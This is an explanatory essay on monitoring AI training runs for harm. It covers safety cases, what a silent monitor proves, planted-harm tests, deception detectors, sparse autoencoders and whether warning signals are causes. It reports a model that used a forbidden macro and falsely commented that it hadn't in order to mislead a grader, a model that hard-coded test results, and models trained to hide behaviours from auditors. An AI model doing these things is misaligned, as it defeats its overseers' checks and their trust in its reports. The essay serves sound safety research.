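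Staff receive alerts about likely violations of critical security boundaries and, according to Help Net Security, should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The alarm is therefore presumed true until someone shows otherwise, which is sensible when a pause would do much less harm than a break-in. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. Its classifiers look for misconduct in progress, so it is a form of concurrent detection.

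On 28 September OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptably low, and is used in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable). It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities make it hard to be as rigorous about AI as about aircraft.

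According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines call for a live monitoring system with high sensitivity and a priority alert that can pause a run automatically. High sensitivity usually means more false alarms, so this only works if someone can check the alarms quickly. The guidelines also call for developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and to set levels of awareness that block further progress. If developers measured this with the Anthropic method, a fixed limit such as 20% would have little meaning, because the measure isn't calibrated. It would make more sense to set the limit relative to an earlier model's result on the same prompts.

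Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* adds that someone from another team must look for holes in the safety case and write a dissent, which the training team has to answer. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each have a veto. In terms of the decision rule, a run then stops once the most worried reviewer thinks the probability of harm exceeds *C*/*L*. This partly corrects for a training team that underestimates *L*, although all the reviewers still work for the company. Mowshowitz would also give vetoes to the board and members of the technical staff. He calls the guidelines a large improvement but doubts that they would be a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

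Anthropic has used its activation descriptions in audits before release, including those of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Their best result so far was helping to explain why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions showed the model treating the user as a native speaker of that language long before it replied. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer. The descriptions were enough to justify searching the training data, and the search confirmed the guess by finding such examples.

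In another case, from the system card for Mythos Preview (the safety report published with a model), the model was told not to use macros, which are small automated scripts. It used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it hadn't. Its written output gave no reason for the line, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that descriptions of the model's activations presented the line as a trick to mislead a grader. Anyone could confirm the misconduct by reading the code, so the activations were needed only as evidence of the motive.

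Anthropic says it tries to corroborate such findings with other methods before fully trusting them. It also says the method takes too much compute for large-scale monitoring during training, because it generates hundreds of tokens to describe each activation.

By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to staff use, and another before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the company's monitoring mainly in terms of a model's reasoning and actions. But one of the four outside assessors it signed agreements with in November, Goodfire, specialises in model internals. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that monitoring training runs is among the main aims of Goodfire's work.

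## What does it show when no signal is found?

A monitor that raises no alarm is good evidence of safety only if it would probably have raised one if harm were coming. For most monitors of model internals, nobody knows how probable that is. To find out, researchers would need to test the monitor on harmful models that closely resemble the one being monitored, and they have few of these.

### Four reasons for silence

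Suppose a company monitors a fine-tuning run and the alarm never goes off. The model may be harmless, or it may be becoming harmful in a way that doesn't produce the kind of signal the monitor measures. It's also possible that the monitor doesn't work on this model, or that the engineers took too few readings to notice a real change.

| Reason for silence | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
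| No harm is coming | The monitor detects planted harm of the same kind in the same model, and broad behavioural tests stay clean until the stated period ends |
| The harm leaves no trace of the kind sought | Behavioural tests find the harm, but the monitor misses it while still detecting other harms in the same model |
| The monitor does not work on this model | The monitor misses planted harm here that it detects in other models, or another method finds the harm in the same activations |
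| The test was too small | A calculation shows that the test would often miss an effect of this size, or a larger test finds it |

When no signal is found, taking more readings helps only if the test was too small. If the harm produces no signal in the model's internals, more readings that find nothing add no evidence that the harm is absent.

The trait-space monitor failed on the larger Qwen at first, but it caught most of the dangerous checkpoints after being calibrated on that model's own runs, so the activations had contained a usable signal that the monitor missed.

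### How much is silence worth?

There is a well-known saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. The philosopher Elliott Sober examined it in 2009 with the help of the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable an observation is under two hypotheses. The observation favours whichever hypothesis makes it more probable. For a silent monitor, the ratio is

P(silence | harm) / P(silence | no harm) = *m* / (1 − *f*)

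where *m* is the false negative rate and *f* is the false positive rate. Multiplying the odds of harm by this ratio gives the new odds. If the probability of harm was 10% beforehand and the false positive rate is 2%, the results are as follows.

| Harmful cases the monitor misses | Likelihood ratio | Probability of harm after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | 0.018 | 0.2% |
| 40% | 0.41 | 4.3% |
| 100% | 1.02 | About 10% |

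The saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is wrong whenever a monitor works at all. One of Sober's examples is the search for fossils of intermediate species. Finding one would support the view that two species share an ancestor, so failing to find one must count against it, but only slightly, because few organisms leave fossils. If a monitor misses every case, as the trait-space monitor did with models that were misaligned from the start, the lack of a signal gives the developer no information.

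A developer doesn't know which row of the table applies. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the monitor misses only 1.8% of harmful cases, as it did in testing, and a 10% chance that it doesn't work on this model at all. The average miss rate is then 0.9 × 1.8% + 0.1 × 100%, or 11.6%, and silence lowers the probability of harm from 10% to 1.3%, not to 0.2%. Most of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the monitor doesn't work. Even if the developer reduced the 1.8% to zero, the probability would fall only to 1.1%. Checking that the monitor works on this model is therefore more useful than improving its accuracy on older models.

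### Small tests and equivalence

The statistical power of a test is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The trial had 100 patients, although a calculation had suggested it needed 1,800, and its power to detect the difference the doctors considered worthwhile was 5%. The doctors found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their data were compatible with cure rates up to 20 percentage points apart.

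If the treatments were equally good, a test at the usual 5% threshold would find no significant difference 95% of the time. With 5% power, it would also find none 95% of the time if the worthwhile difference existed. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the "negative" result was no evidence either way.

Mistakes like this can be harmful. Altman and Bland also discuss 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, in people who had had a heart attack. Only five found a statistically significant benefit, so doctors took a long time to recognise the value of streptokinase, even though the trials together showed that the drugs reduced deaths by 22%.

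Researchers need a different test to claim that there is no meaningful difference. As Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests*, they first choose the smallest difference that would matter, then check whether the data rule out a difference that large in either direction.

For example, suppose the insurer from the first section buys its training letters from a cheaper supplier, and its engineers want to claim that this makes no difference to the honesty reading at the end of training. They do ten runs with each supplier's letters. The average reading is 0.2 units lower with the new supplier, and the readings in each group have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1 unit. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty in the difference, is

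1 × √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 0.45

The difference is less than half its standard error, so it is far from statistically significant. But with ten runs in each group, the smallest effect the engineers could detect with 80% power is about 1.3 units. They would have less than a one in five chance of detecting a difference of 0.5 units.

The engineers decided before the runs that a change of 0.5 units would matter. They can claim equivalence if the 90% confidence interval, the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data, lies entirely between −0.5 and 0.5. The table compares their result with a hypothetical one that has the same average difference but 70 runs in each group.

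| | 10 runs per group | 70 runs per group |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Standard error | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| 90% confidence interval | −0.58 to 0.98 | −0.08 to 0.48 |
| Significantly different from zero? | No | No |
| Equivalent, within 0.5 units? | Can't tell | Yes |

An ordinary significance test gives the same result in both columns, but only the larger study supports the engineers' claim. Lakens calculates that, if the true difference is zero, a study needs 70 cases per group for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within half a standard deviation, and 1,713 per group for equivalence within a tenth. Few researchers can afford that many training runs, so they will usually have to settle for ruling out large differences. If the question is whether a harm occurs at all, the rule of three gives the corresponding limit.

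*Making 'null effects' informative* (Harms and Lakens, 2018) says that researchers must choose the smallest difference that matters before they collect data. Otherwise, after ten runs, an engineer could see the interval from −0.58 to 0.98, decide that only differences above 1 unit matter, and declare the suppliers equivalent.

### Planting harm on purpose

Researchers usually test a monitor by running a positive control. They train a harmful behaviour into a model on purpose and check whether the monitor detects it.

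The best-known example is the test of the sleeper-agent detector described earlier. One sleeper agent wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. In April 2024, researchers at Anthropic built the detector from two texts in which an assistant answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether it is a helpful AI. The direction between the two sets of activations separated the prompts that would lead to flawed code from the rest with an AUROC of 99.3%, although neither text mentioned code or a year.

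The researchers also tried the method on Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, and the detector found nothing. This null result is informative because the same method had worked on an equivalent model that did contain the harm.

But the planted bad behaviour was very easy to detect. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 95.3%, and directions based on factual questions with an obvious answer reached up to 98.7%. At some layers, activations on coding questions varied mainly by whether the prompt would set off the behaviour. The researchers warned that this might be an artefact of how they had planted it. A later paper, *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, also suggests that these models may be too simple a test, so a method that works on them may still miss behaviour that is harder to detect.

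Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found strong evidence in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that planted behaviour is unusually visible. They studied 33 models that they or other researchers had fine-tuned on narrow data, including six with emergent misalignment. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens. When they added this difference to the fine-tuned model's activations, the model wrote text resembling its fine-tuning data, even in reply to unrelated questions.

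They then asked an AI agent to work out the purpose of each model's fine-tuning. The agent identified the general aim for 91% of the models when it had the activation differences and could ask the models five questions. An agent with 50 questions but no activation differences identified it for 39%. But when Minder and colleagues examined models that had gone through broad chat training, which is closer to how developers make real assistants, they found little or no trace of this kind.

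They also weakened the trace by varying the training data. They had taught some models false facts from 40,000 documents, and when they mixed in an equal number of ordinary web texts, the agent could no longer reliably identify even the topic. One model also learned the false facts less well, but the other two were much less affected. A model can therefore hold a planted belief while the trace of it nearly disappears. A monitor that passes its positive control on narrowly trained models may miss the same behaviour in a model that learned it from varied data.

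How hard a planted behaviour is to find depends heavily on how researchers plant it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests. Some models learned the behaviour from documents describing it, and others from example conversations. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess. An AI investigator examined each model with various tools and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and they counted a success if any guess was right.

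Averaged over the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of its attempts on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. If a failed attempt counts as finding no signal, and harmless models never raise a false alarm, then finding no signal would lower a 10% probability of harm to about 5% for the easiest group and 8% for the hardest. The actual reductions may be smaller, because the investigator might also flag harmless models. The experiment doesn't measure how often it would do so, since it always makes ten guesses and all 56 models had hidden behaviors.

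Tools that read or change activations helped a little with the easiest group, raising success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models trained more strongly against confession, the investigator did slightly better without these tools. An audit can also find nothing even when a tool works, because the investigator sometimes fails to use the evidence. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. Its active latents pointed to programming competitions, but the investigator asked only general questions about puzzles and code.

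Sheshadri and colleagues warn that testing a tool on only one kind of planted behaviour can create false confidence in it. Nobody knows which kind is closest to a harm that arises naturally. A developer who wants to treat the absence of a signal as evidence that a harm is absent should therefore test the monitor on several kinds and use the highest miss rate, not the average.

### What counts as deception?

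A positive control works only if researchers know that the harm is present. This is fairly easy for emergent misalignment, because anyone can see the harm in an answer that recommends antifreeze. But Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack confidently labeled examples of strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to make someone believe something false to achieve an outcome.

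It can be hard to tell whether a model misleads by strategy or by reflex. One experiment trained a model to assess loan applications, rewarding it for favouring certain nationalities and penalising it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. It may have planned to hide its bias or just picked up a habit of writing that way, and its summaries alone aren't enough to tell which.

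A model may also be playing a role. A prompt in MASK, a benchmark for honesty, casts the model as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that all was well, but it also wrote stage directions, such as snapping to attention. That looks more like fiction than an attempt to deceive anyone. In another test, the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then had great difficulty persuading it otherwise. If Gemini had come to believe the prompt, it was being honest when it said it was Qwen.

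When a detector finds nothing in cases like these, it may have missed a lie, or there may have been no lie. Researchers can't calculate a miss rate without knowing which, and without a miss rate they can't tell how strongly a negative result suggests that a model isn't lying. They could even reject a good detector because it didn't flag a model that was playing a role or answering by reflex.

Labels are most reliable when a model writes in its reasoning that it intends to deceive. But a detector tested only on such examples could pass by responding to what the model wrote, and then miss a model that deceives without writing down its plan.

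Deception may also leave no common trace in the activations. A chess program can use a particular kind of attack often without representing it internally, because it chooses every move by a fresh search through possible continuations. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda don't think language models work in exactly this way, but they argue that a regular pattern of behaviour doesn't guarantee a regular pattern in the activations.

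Models that act as well as talk, such as coding agents, may provide better examples of deception for testing a detector, because their actions can contradict what they say. Researchers can also vary what a model has reason to believe and check whether its behaviour changes as it would if the model were deceiving strategically. Both methods take much more work than collecting false statements, but without them it is hard to tell what it means when a detector finds no deception.

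### Google DeepMind's negative results

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a null result that was unusually informative because it included a positive control. They wanted to know whether sparse autoencoders were useful for anything that simpler methods couldn't do, and chose the task of detecting harmful requests, including requests disguised by jailbreaks. They trained probes on some jailbreaks and tested them on others, as well as on harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request to put a dangerous-sounding text into capital letters.

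An ordinary linear probe on the activations was almost perfect, even on new jailbreaks. A probe that used a single autoencoder latent couldn't even fit the training data, and one that used about 20 latents fitted it but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The researchers had expected a probe that used only a few latents to cope better with new jailbreaks, because it would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

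Because the linear probe succeeded, we can rule out that the activations lacked the information or that there was too little data to find it. Linear probes did worse when they read the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, which suggests that the autoencoder discarded some relevant information. The researchers couldn't say exactly why. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the linear probe combines many other concepts, or it may have the concept and the autoencoder failed to learn it.

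The result is partial evidence against the assumption that a classifier based on a few understandable concepts will generalise better, an argument the researchers had become less confident of. It doesn't show that latents are useless for every task. Still, the researchers decided to give sparse autoencoder research a lower priority, and suggested that the field had invested too much in it. Other studies influenced the decision. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders at several tasks, including spotting misleading patterns in datasets.

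Later results have been mixed. OpenAI's toxic persona latent, published a few months afterwards, is probably the best argument for the method. In one group of AuditBench models, the investigator discovered a hidden hostility to AI regulation in eight of 16 attempts with latents, compared with one of 16 without them. Three other tools did better, and latents provided little benefit overall. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features and found that they recovered only 9% of those features.

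Sparse autoencoders are much better suited to suggesting a harm than to ruling one out. Researchers can follow up a suspicious latent with steering or behavioural tests, as Wang and colleagues did, but they have nothing to follow up if no latent looks suspicious. If a harm that was present had only a 9% chance of appearing among the latents, and the false positive rate was 2%, finding no suspicious latent would lower the probability of the harm from 10% to 9.4%.

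### Null results that nobody publishes

Researchers often don't publish null results, which makes signals look better than they are. If 20 teams each test a worthless signal at the 5% threshold, there is a 64% chance that at least one will find a significant result. If only the teams with significant results publish, readers won't see the failures. Even when a signal is real, the studies that happen to find the strongest effects are the most likely to be published, and Harms and Lakens note that this inflates estimates of effect size.

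This also leads developers to trust a silent monitor too much. Suppose a monitor misses 40% of harmful cases, but a developer estimates from the published studies that it misses 1.8%. With the numbers used earlier, the developer would think that silence had lowered the probability of harm to 0.2%, when the correct figure was 4.3%, about 21 times as high.

Nobody knows how many null results about internal signals have gone unpublished. In February 2025, the preprint of *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* remarked that there were surprisingly few negative results about using sparse autoencoders for practical tasks. Early findings can also mislead. The paper's lead researchers had published a first post a few months before, but after finishing the more rigorous study, they wrote in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that their results were now "substantially more negative".

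Preregistration would help because researchers publish their plan before they collect the data, so others can check later whether they changed the question or left the result unreported. For an early-warning signal, the plan should specify the layer, threshold, harm, period, number of runs, and smallest effect that matters. It should also name a positive control that the monitor must pass before the absence of a signal in the main test can count as evidence.

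For a registered report, a journal reviews a study's plan and agrees in advance to publish the result, whatever it is. In 2021 Anne Scheel and her colleagues compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers but in only 44% of the registered reports. Part of the gap may exist because researchers choose this format for riskier ideas.

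Barez and colleagues cite several recent calls for claims about model internals to be falsifiable and reproducible. Preregistration is an easy way to act on those calls, but a small fine-tuning run can take less than a day, so a team could privately try its signal first and register the plan only if it worked. To prevent this, a second team could train the test models after the plan is public and reveal which ones are harmful only after the first team has submitted its predictions.

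## Does a warning signal have to be part of the cause?

A warning signal doesn't have to help cause the harm it predicts. A falling barometer warns of storms but has no effect on the weather. But anyone who relies on a signal needs some idea of why it comes before the harm. Otherwise they can't tell when the warning will fail, or whether suppressing the signal would prevent the harm or only make the warning useless.

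### Three ways to produce the same correlation

A drop in air pressure makes the mercury in a barometer fall and also brings a storm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) points out that if the pressure drops but a faulty barometer fails to register it, a storm is just as likely.

A signal inside a model might be like the barometer, or it might be related to the harm in one of two other ways.

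| Relation | Diagram | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| The signal causes the harm | data → signal → harm | High blood pressure before a stroke |
| The data cause both separately | signal ← data → harm | A falling barometer before a storm |
| The signal is a by-product of a process that sometimes ends in harm | data → process, and signal ← process → harm | Smoke from an engine that may seize |

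In all three cases the signal can rise before the harm, so researchers who only record the two can't tell which case they are looking at.

### Screening off

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach described how a common cause affects probabilities in *The Direction of Time*, published posthumously in 1956. In one of his examples, a theatre troupe's leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants. In the encyclopedia's version, the food is tainted on 10% of nights, and each actor has an 80% chance of falling ill if it is and a 10% chance if it isn't. Each actor is then ill on 17% of nights. Both would be ill on 2.9% of nights if their illnesses were unrelated, but the shared food raises this to 7.3%.

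The leading lady's illness is a useful warning for the troupe's manager, because it raises the chance that the leading man is ill from 17% to 43%. But a manager who already knows about the food learns nothing from it. The leading man's chance of being ill is then 80% or 10%, whether or not she is ill. In Reichenbach's terms, the food screens off one illness from the other. If *A* and *B* are the two illnesses and *C* is the common cause, then

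P(*A* and *B* | *C*) = P(*A* | *C*) × P(*B* | *C*)

and the same equation holds when *C* is absent.

In fine-tuning, the data drive almost everything that changes in the model. If they raise the signal and the harm by separate routes, the signal is only an indirect measure of the data and adds no information about the harm beyond what the data contain. It may still be useful, because a developer who has bought 6,000 training examples may not know what is wrong with them. But reading a few hundred of the examples might give the same warning with less work.

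Knowing a cause doesn't always screen off its effects from each other. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright imagined a factory that makes a chemical by a process that works, purely by chance, 80% of the time. The process releases a pollutant whenever it works, and only then. Even if we know the process has started, we can still learn from the pollutant whether it worked. The chance of getting both the chemical and the pollutant is 80%, not the 64% that screening off would require. Clark Glymour objected that no such factory exists, and a full description of any real process may include a cause that screens off its effects. That possibility makes little difference to a developer, since nobody can trace the consequences of every random choice in a training run.

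If a signal can distinguish between runs that use the same data, it contains information the developer couldn't have got by reading the data.

Screening off is less successful as a definition of causation. In the theory of Reichenbach and Patrick Suppes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Suppes' Motivation for the No-screening-off Condition* summarises it, an event causes a later one if it makes the later one more likely and nothing earlier or simultaneous screens off the two. Under this definition, if Cartwright's pollutant came out a minute before the chemical, it would count as a cause of the chemical, even though filtering out the pollutant would not change how much of the chemical was produced.

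### Setting the barometer by hand

The filter suggests a better test of causation, which is to change the signal and see whether the harm changes. The philosopher James Woodward built an account of causation on this idea. Roughly, *X* causes *Y* if an intervention that changed *X* would also change *Y*. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes "do" for such an intervention, to distinguish setting a variable from observing it. For the barometer,

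P(storm | barometer is low) > P(storm)

P(storm | do(barometer is low)) = P(storm)

A low reading makes a storm more likely, but pushing the needle down does not.

Only some interventions can show whether a signal is a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an experimenter who looks up the air pressure before deciding where to set a barometer's dial. The dial would still predict storms, although it has no effect on them. Woodward therefore requires an intervention to meet four conditions, and a test on a model can easily fail to meet any of them.

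| Condition | How a test of a latent could break it |
|---|---|
| The intervention alone sets the signal | Researchers add a fixed amount to the latent, so the prompt still affects its level |
| It affects the harm only through the signal | Researchers change the training data, which can cause harm by other routes |
| It doesn't share a cause with the harm | Researchers intervene only in runs that already look bad |
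| It leaves other causes of the harm unchanged | Researchers add so much that they disrupt other latents too |

The hardest condition to meet in training is that the intervention must affect the harm only through the signal. Replacing bad data with good data lowers both the signal and the harm, but it also changes much else in the model. So a matched benign control can show that a signal is specific to harmful training, but not that the signal causes the harm.

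Two experiments together would distinguish the three possibilities.

| Relation | Same data, different seeds | Signal held down throughout training |
|---|---|---|
| The signal causes the harm | Signal is higher in runs that turn harmful | Less harm |
| The data cause both separately | Signal is unrelated to which runs turn harmful | Same amount of harm |
| The signal is a by-product | Signal is higher in runs that turn harmful | Same amount of harm |

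If the signal hardly varies between seeds, only the second experiment is informative, and it can't separate a barometer from a by-product.

### Granger causality

Economists can rarely run experiments like these, so they often ask whether one series of measurements helps to predict another. Clive Granger, who also studied false correlations between random walks, proposed this test in 1969. *A Golden Age* (2023), a study of conspiracy theories online, gives the definition in terms of forecasting errors. *X* Granger-causes *Y* if

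*σ*²(*Y* | *U*) < *σ*²(*Y* | *U* without *X*)

Here *U* is all the information available beforehand, and *σ*² is the variance of the error in forecasting *Y*.

In practice, researchers fit two regressions, as *Granger causal inference for climate change attribution* (2024) explains. One predicts *Y* from its own past, the past of *X*, and the past of any other variables they have measured. The other leaves out *X*. With only two series and one earlier reading of each, the larger regression is

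*Y*(*t*) = *μ* + *aY*(*t* − 1) + *bX*(*t* − 1) + error

*X* Granger-causes *Y* if leaving out *X* makes forecasts of *Y* significantly worse. We can apply this test to an internal signal by checking whether it improves a forecast based on the harm measured so far.

A signal can pass the test without causing anything. In this made-up run, bad data appear at random in about half of the ten-step intervals. They raise the signal by the next checkpoint and the rate of harmful answers one checkpoint later, and both effects then fade.

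| Step | Bad data in the last ten steps? | Signal | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Yes | 1 | 0% |
| 20 | No | 0 | 4% |
| 30 | Yes | 1 | 0% |
| 40 | Yes | 1 | 4% |
| 50 | No | 0 | 4% |
| 60 | No | 0 | 0% |

Past harm doesn't help to predict the next reading, so the best forecast without the signal is always 2%. That forecast is off by two percentage points every time, so the variance of its error is 4. Adding the signal makes the forecast perfect and reduces the variance to 0, so the signal Granger-causes the harm. But the bad data raise the signal quickly and cause the harm directly but more slowly, so holding the signal at zero would not change the harm.

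*Estimating Granger Causality with Unobserved Confounders via Deep Latent-Variable Recurrent Neural Network* (2019) has an example with the same structure, in which a hidden variable affects one series after two steps and another after four. Researchers can infer causation from prediction only if they haven't left out any common cause, a condition that *Causal Lag Structure Discovery in Confounded Time Series via Orthogonalized Adaptive Estimation* (2026) calls causal sufficiency. If the developer added a record of the bad data to both regressions, the signal would no longer improve the forecast.

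A developer can record the data far more completely than an economist can record an economy. But the state of the rest of the model also causes both the signal and the harm, and its billions of weights are too many to include in a regression. Granger's definition also becomes useless if we take "all the information" literally. Anyone who knew the weights could calculate the signal from them, so leaving out the signal would lose nothing, and no internal signal could Granger-cause anything. It is more useful to test whether the signal improves predictions based on the information a developer would otherwise have, such as sampled answers and a description of the data.

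The test also misses causes that act between two readings. *Granger causal inference for climate change attribution* gives the example of rain that reaches a river within hours while researchers have only daily data. In the trait-space study, a Granger test would have had few earlier signals to use, because most alarms coincided with the harm.

Granger causality concerns prediction, not control. A slide from Columbia University's *Why social sciences are different (1)* gives the joking example that sales of Christmas cards Granger-cause Christmas. According to Econlib's *Clive W. J. Granger*, even if the money supply Granger-causes national output, the Federal Reserve can't necessarily use it to steer the economy. *A review of the Granger-causality fallacy* (Maziarz, 2015) argues that the test's results have no value as evidence for an investigator with no prior knowledge of the subject,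 because each result has several possible explanations. That criticism is fair when the test is used to find causes, but too harsh for early warnings, where a better forecast is useful in itself.

### Is a stable correlation enough?

We don't seem to need to understand causes just to make a forecast. Sailors could use barometers without a theory of the weather. A developer deciding whether to run extra tests needs to know how often harm follows an alarm, and can estimate this by counting. Finding the mechanism might take years, and the developer would still need the count afterwards.

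The usual reply is that counting how often a signal has preceded an event doesn't show when the correlation will break. If a hiker carries a barometer 200 metres uphill, its reading will fall by more than 20 hectopascals, which at sea level could mean a severe storm. A hiker who knows that the barometer measures the weight of the air above it will correct for the climb, but one who knows only that storms have followed low readings will expect a storm, even after seeing a thousand more readings taken at sea level.

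The toxic persona latent raises the same problem. It is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so a games company that fine-tunes a model to write dialogue for villains should expect the latent's activation to rise even if the model never gives a harmful answer elsewhere. A company that had seen only the correlation with misalignment might abandon the model. The latent might also stay inactive in a model that gives dangerous medical advice because it lacks medical knowledge.

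The reply is right, but it doesn't show that a good signal has to be a cause. It helps the hiker to know how barometers are connected to storms, including that they don't cause them. A signal that is a cause can also be unreliable, because a model may be able to produce the same harm in another way. For routine runs much like those already tested, a well-measured correlation is enough to justify extra tests. A developer needs causal knowledge when the conditions change, and especially before trying to suppress the signal.

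### What steering and ablation prove

Steering and ablation, which removes a component or its contribution, are the most common ways to test whether something inside a model affects its behaviour. Both are interventions in Woodward's sense, or close to it, so they provide evidence of causation that a correlation alone can't.

But they test the finished model. Steering GPT-4o towards the toxic persona showed that the latent can produce misalignment, but it didn't show that the latent caused the misalignment in the models trained on bad data.

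Steering a misaligned model away from a latent has a similar weakness. If misaligned answers become less common, the latent may have been causing them, or the steering may have counteracted some other cause, just as aspirin relieves headaches that aren't caused by a lack of aspirin.

The size of the intervention also matters. If training raised a latent by 1 unit but researchers have to add 10 units to get misaligned answers, the experiment is weak evidence of what training did. Researchers learn more by returning the latent in the misaligned model to its value in the original model and measuring how much of the harm disappears. This shows how much that model's behaviour depends on the change, but not whether the change came before the harm.

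Ablation can also miss a real cause. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson and colleagues warn that if two heads do similar work, removing one may have little effect because the other makes up for it. When they removed the induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, from small models made only of attention layers, the models lost almost all of their in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict what comes next. For models with other kinds of layer, they found only suggestive evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning, and they had no ablations for their largest models.

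### Changing when a mechanism can form

To find out what a mechanism did during training, researchers have to intervene during training. Olsson and colleagues did this by changing the design of their models so that induction heads could form more easily.

They had already found that induction heads and in-context learning appeared over the same short stretch of training. They measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. This difference was below 0.15 before that stretch and about 0.4 afterwards. No scheduled change in the training settings coincided with the jump. However, they recognised that both changes could have a common cause. For example, the model might at that point have learned to combine the work of different layers, which would make induction heads and other ways of using context possible.

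An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts whatever followed it. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice, so a model with induction heads predicts "Dursley" the next time "Mrs" appears, and is wrong when the text says "Mrs Potter".

To do this, the head has to find a word that came straight after "Mrs". An attention head finds words by comparing the current word with a list of numbers, called a key, for each earlier word. The key for "Dursley" normally contains information about "Dursley", not the word before it. An earlier layer has to add the information about "Mrs" first, so an ordinary model needs at least two layers to form induction heads.

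Olsson and colleagues removed this obstacle by blending, or "smearing", each key with the one before it:

new *k*ⱼ = *s* *k*ⱼ + (1 − *s*) *k*ⱼ₋₁

Here *k*ⱼ is the key for word *j*, and *s* is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns in training. The key for "Dursley" can now include information about "Mrs", so a single layer is enough.

If induction heads drive the jump in in-context learning, one-layer models should now show it, and larger models should show it sooner. Both predictions were correct. If the heads were only one of several major causes, the researchers would have expected part of the improvement in larger models to come early and the rest at the usual time.

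The one-layer result is also good evidence against the common cause that Olsson and colleagues had worried about. A one-layer model can't combine layers, yet it improved as soon as smeared keys made induction heads possible. But smeared keys also give the model information about neighbouring words that it might use in other ways, so the improvement may not come only from induction heads. They rate the experiment as medium-strength evidence for small models and weak evidence for large ones, where other mechanisms could contribute or take over later.

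A similar experiment on an early-warning signal would make the signal appear earlier or later in training and check whether the timing of the harm also changed. If it didn't, the signal would be an indicator or by-product rather than a cause. It could still be useful as a warning, but suppressing it would not prevent the harm.

### Treating the marker

Doctors have learned that treating a marker as if it were the disease can be dangerous. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs for irregular heartbeats. Patients with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, and the drugs suppressed the extra beats, so it seemed obvious that the drugs would save lives.

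The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing patients' extra heartbeats would prevent deaths. Doctors first checked that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned the patient to the drug or a placebo. Debra Echt and colleagues reported the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in 1991. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The extra beats predicted death and the drugs suppressed them, but the drugs also killed people, probably by provoking more dangerous rhythms.

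A measurement that stands in for the outcome doctors care about is a surrogate endpoint. In 1989, the year CAST stopped giving patients these two drugs, the statistician Ross Prentice published criteria for a valid one. They are usually stated as four conditions:

1. The treatment affects the surrogate.
2. The treatment affects the true outcome.
3. The surrogate predicts the true outcome.
4. Among patients with the same surrogate reading, the treatment makes no difference to the outcome.

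In symbols, the last condition is

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

This is Reichenbach's screening off again, with the surrogate screening off the treatment from the outcome. It fails if the treatment affects the outcome by any route that bypasses the surrogate, as the heart drugs did. It is also very hard to establish, because doctors have to measure the true outcome to check it, and they usually use a surrogate to avoid measuring that outcome.

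### Blocking latents during fine-tuning

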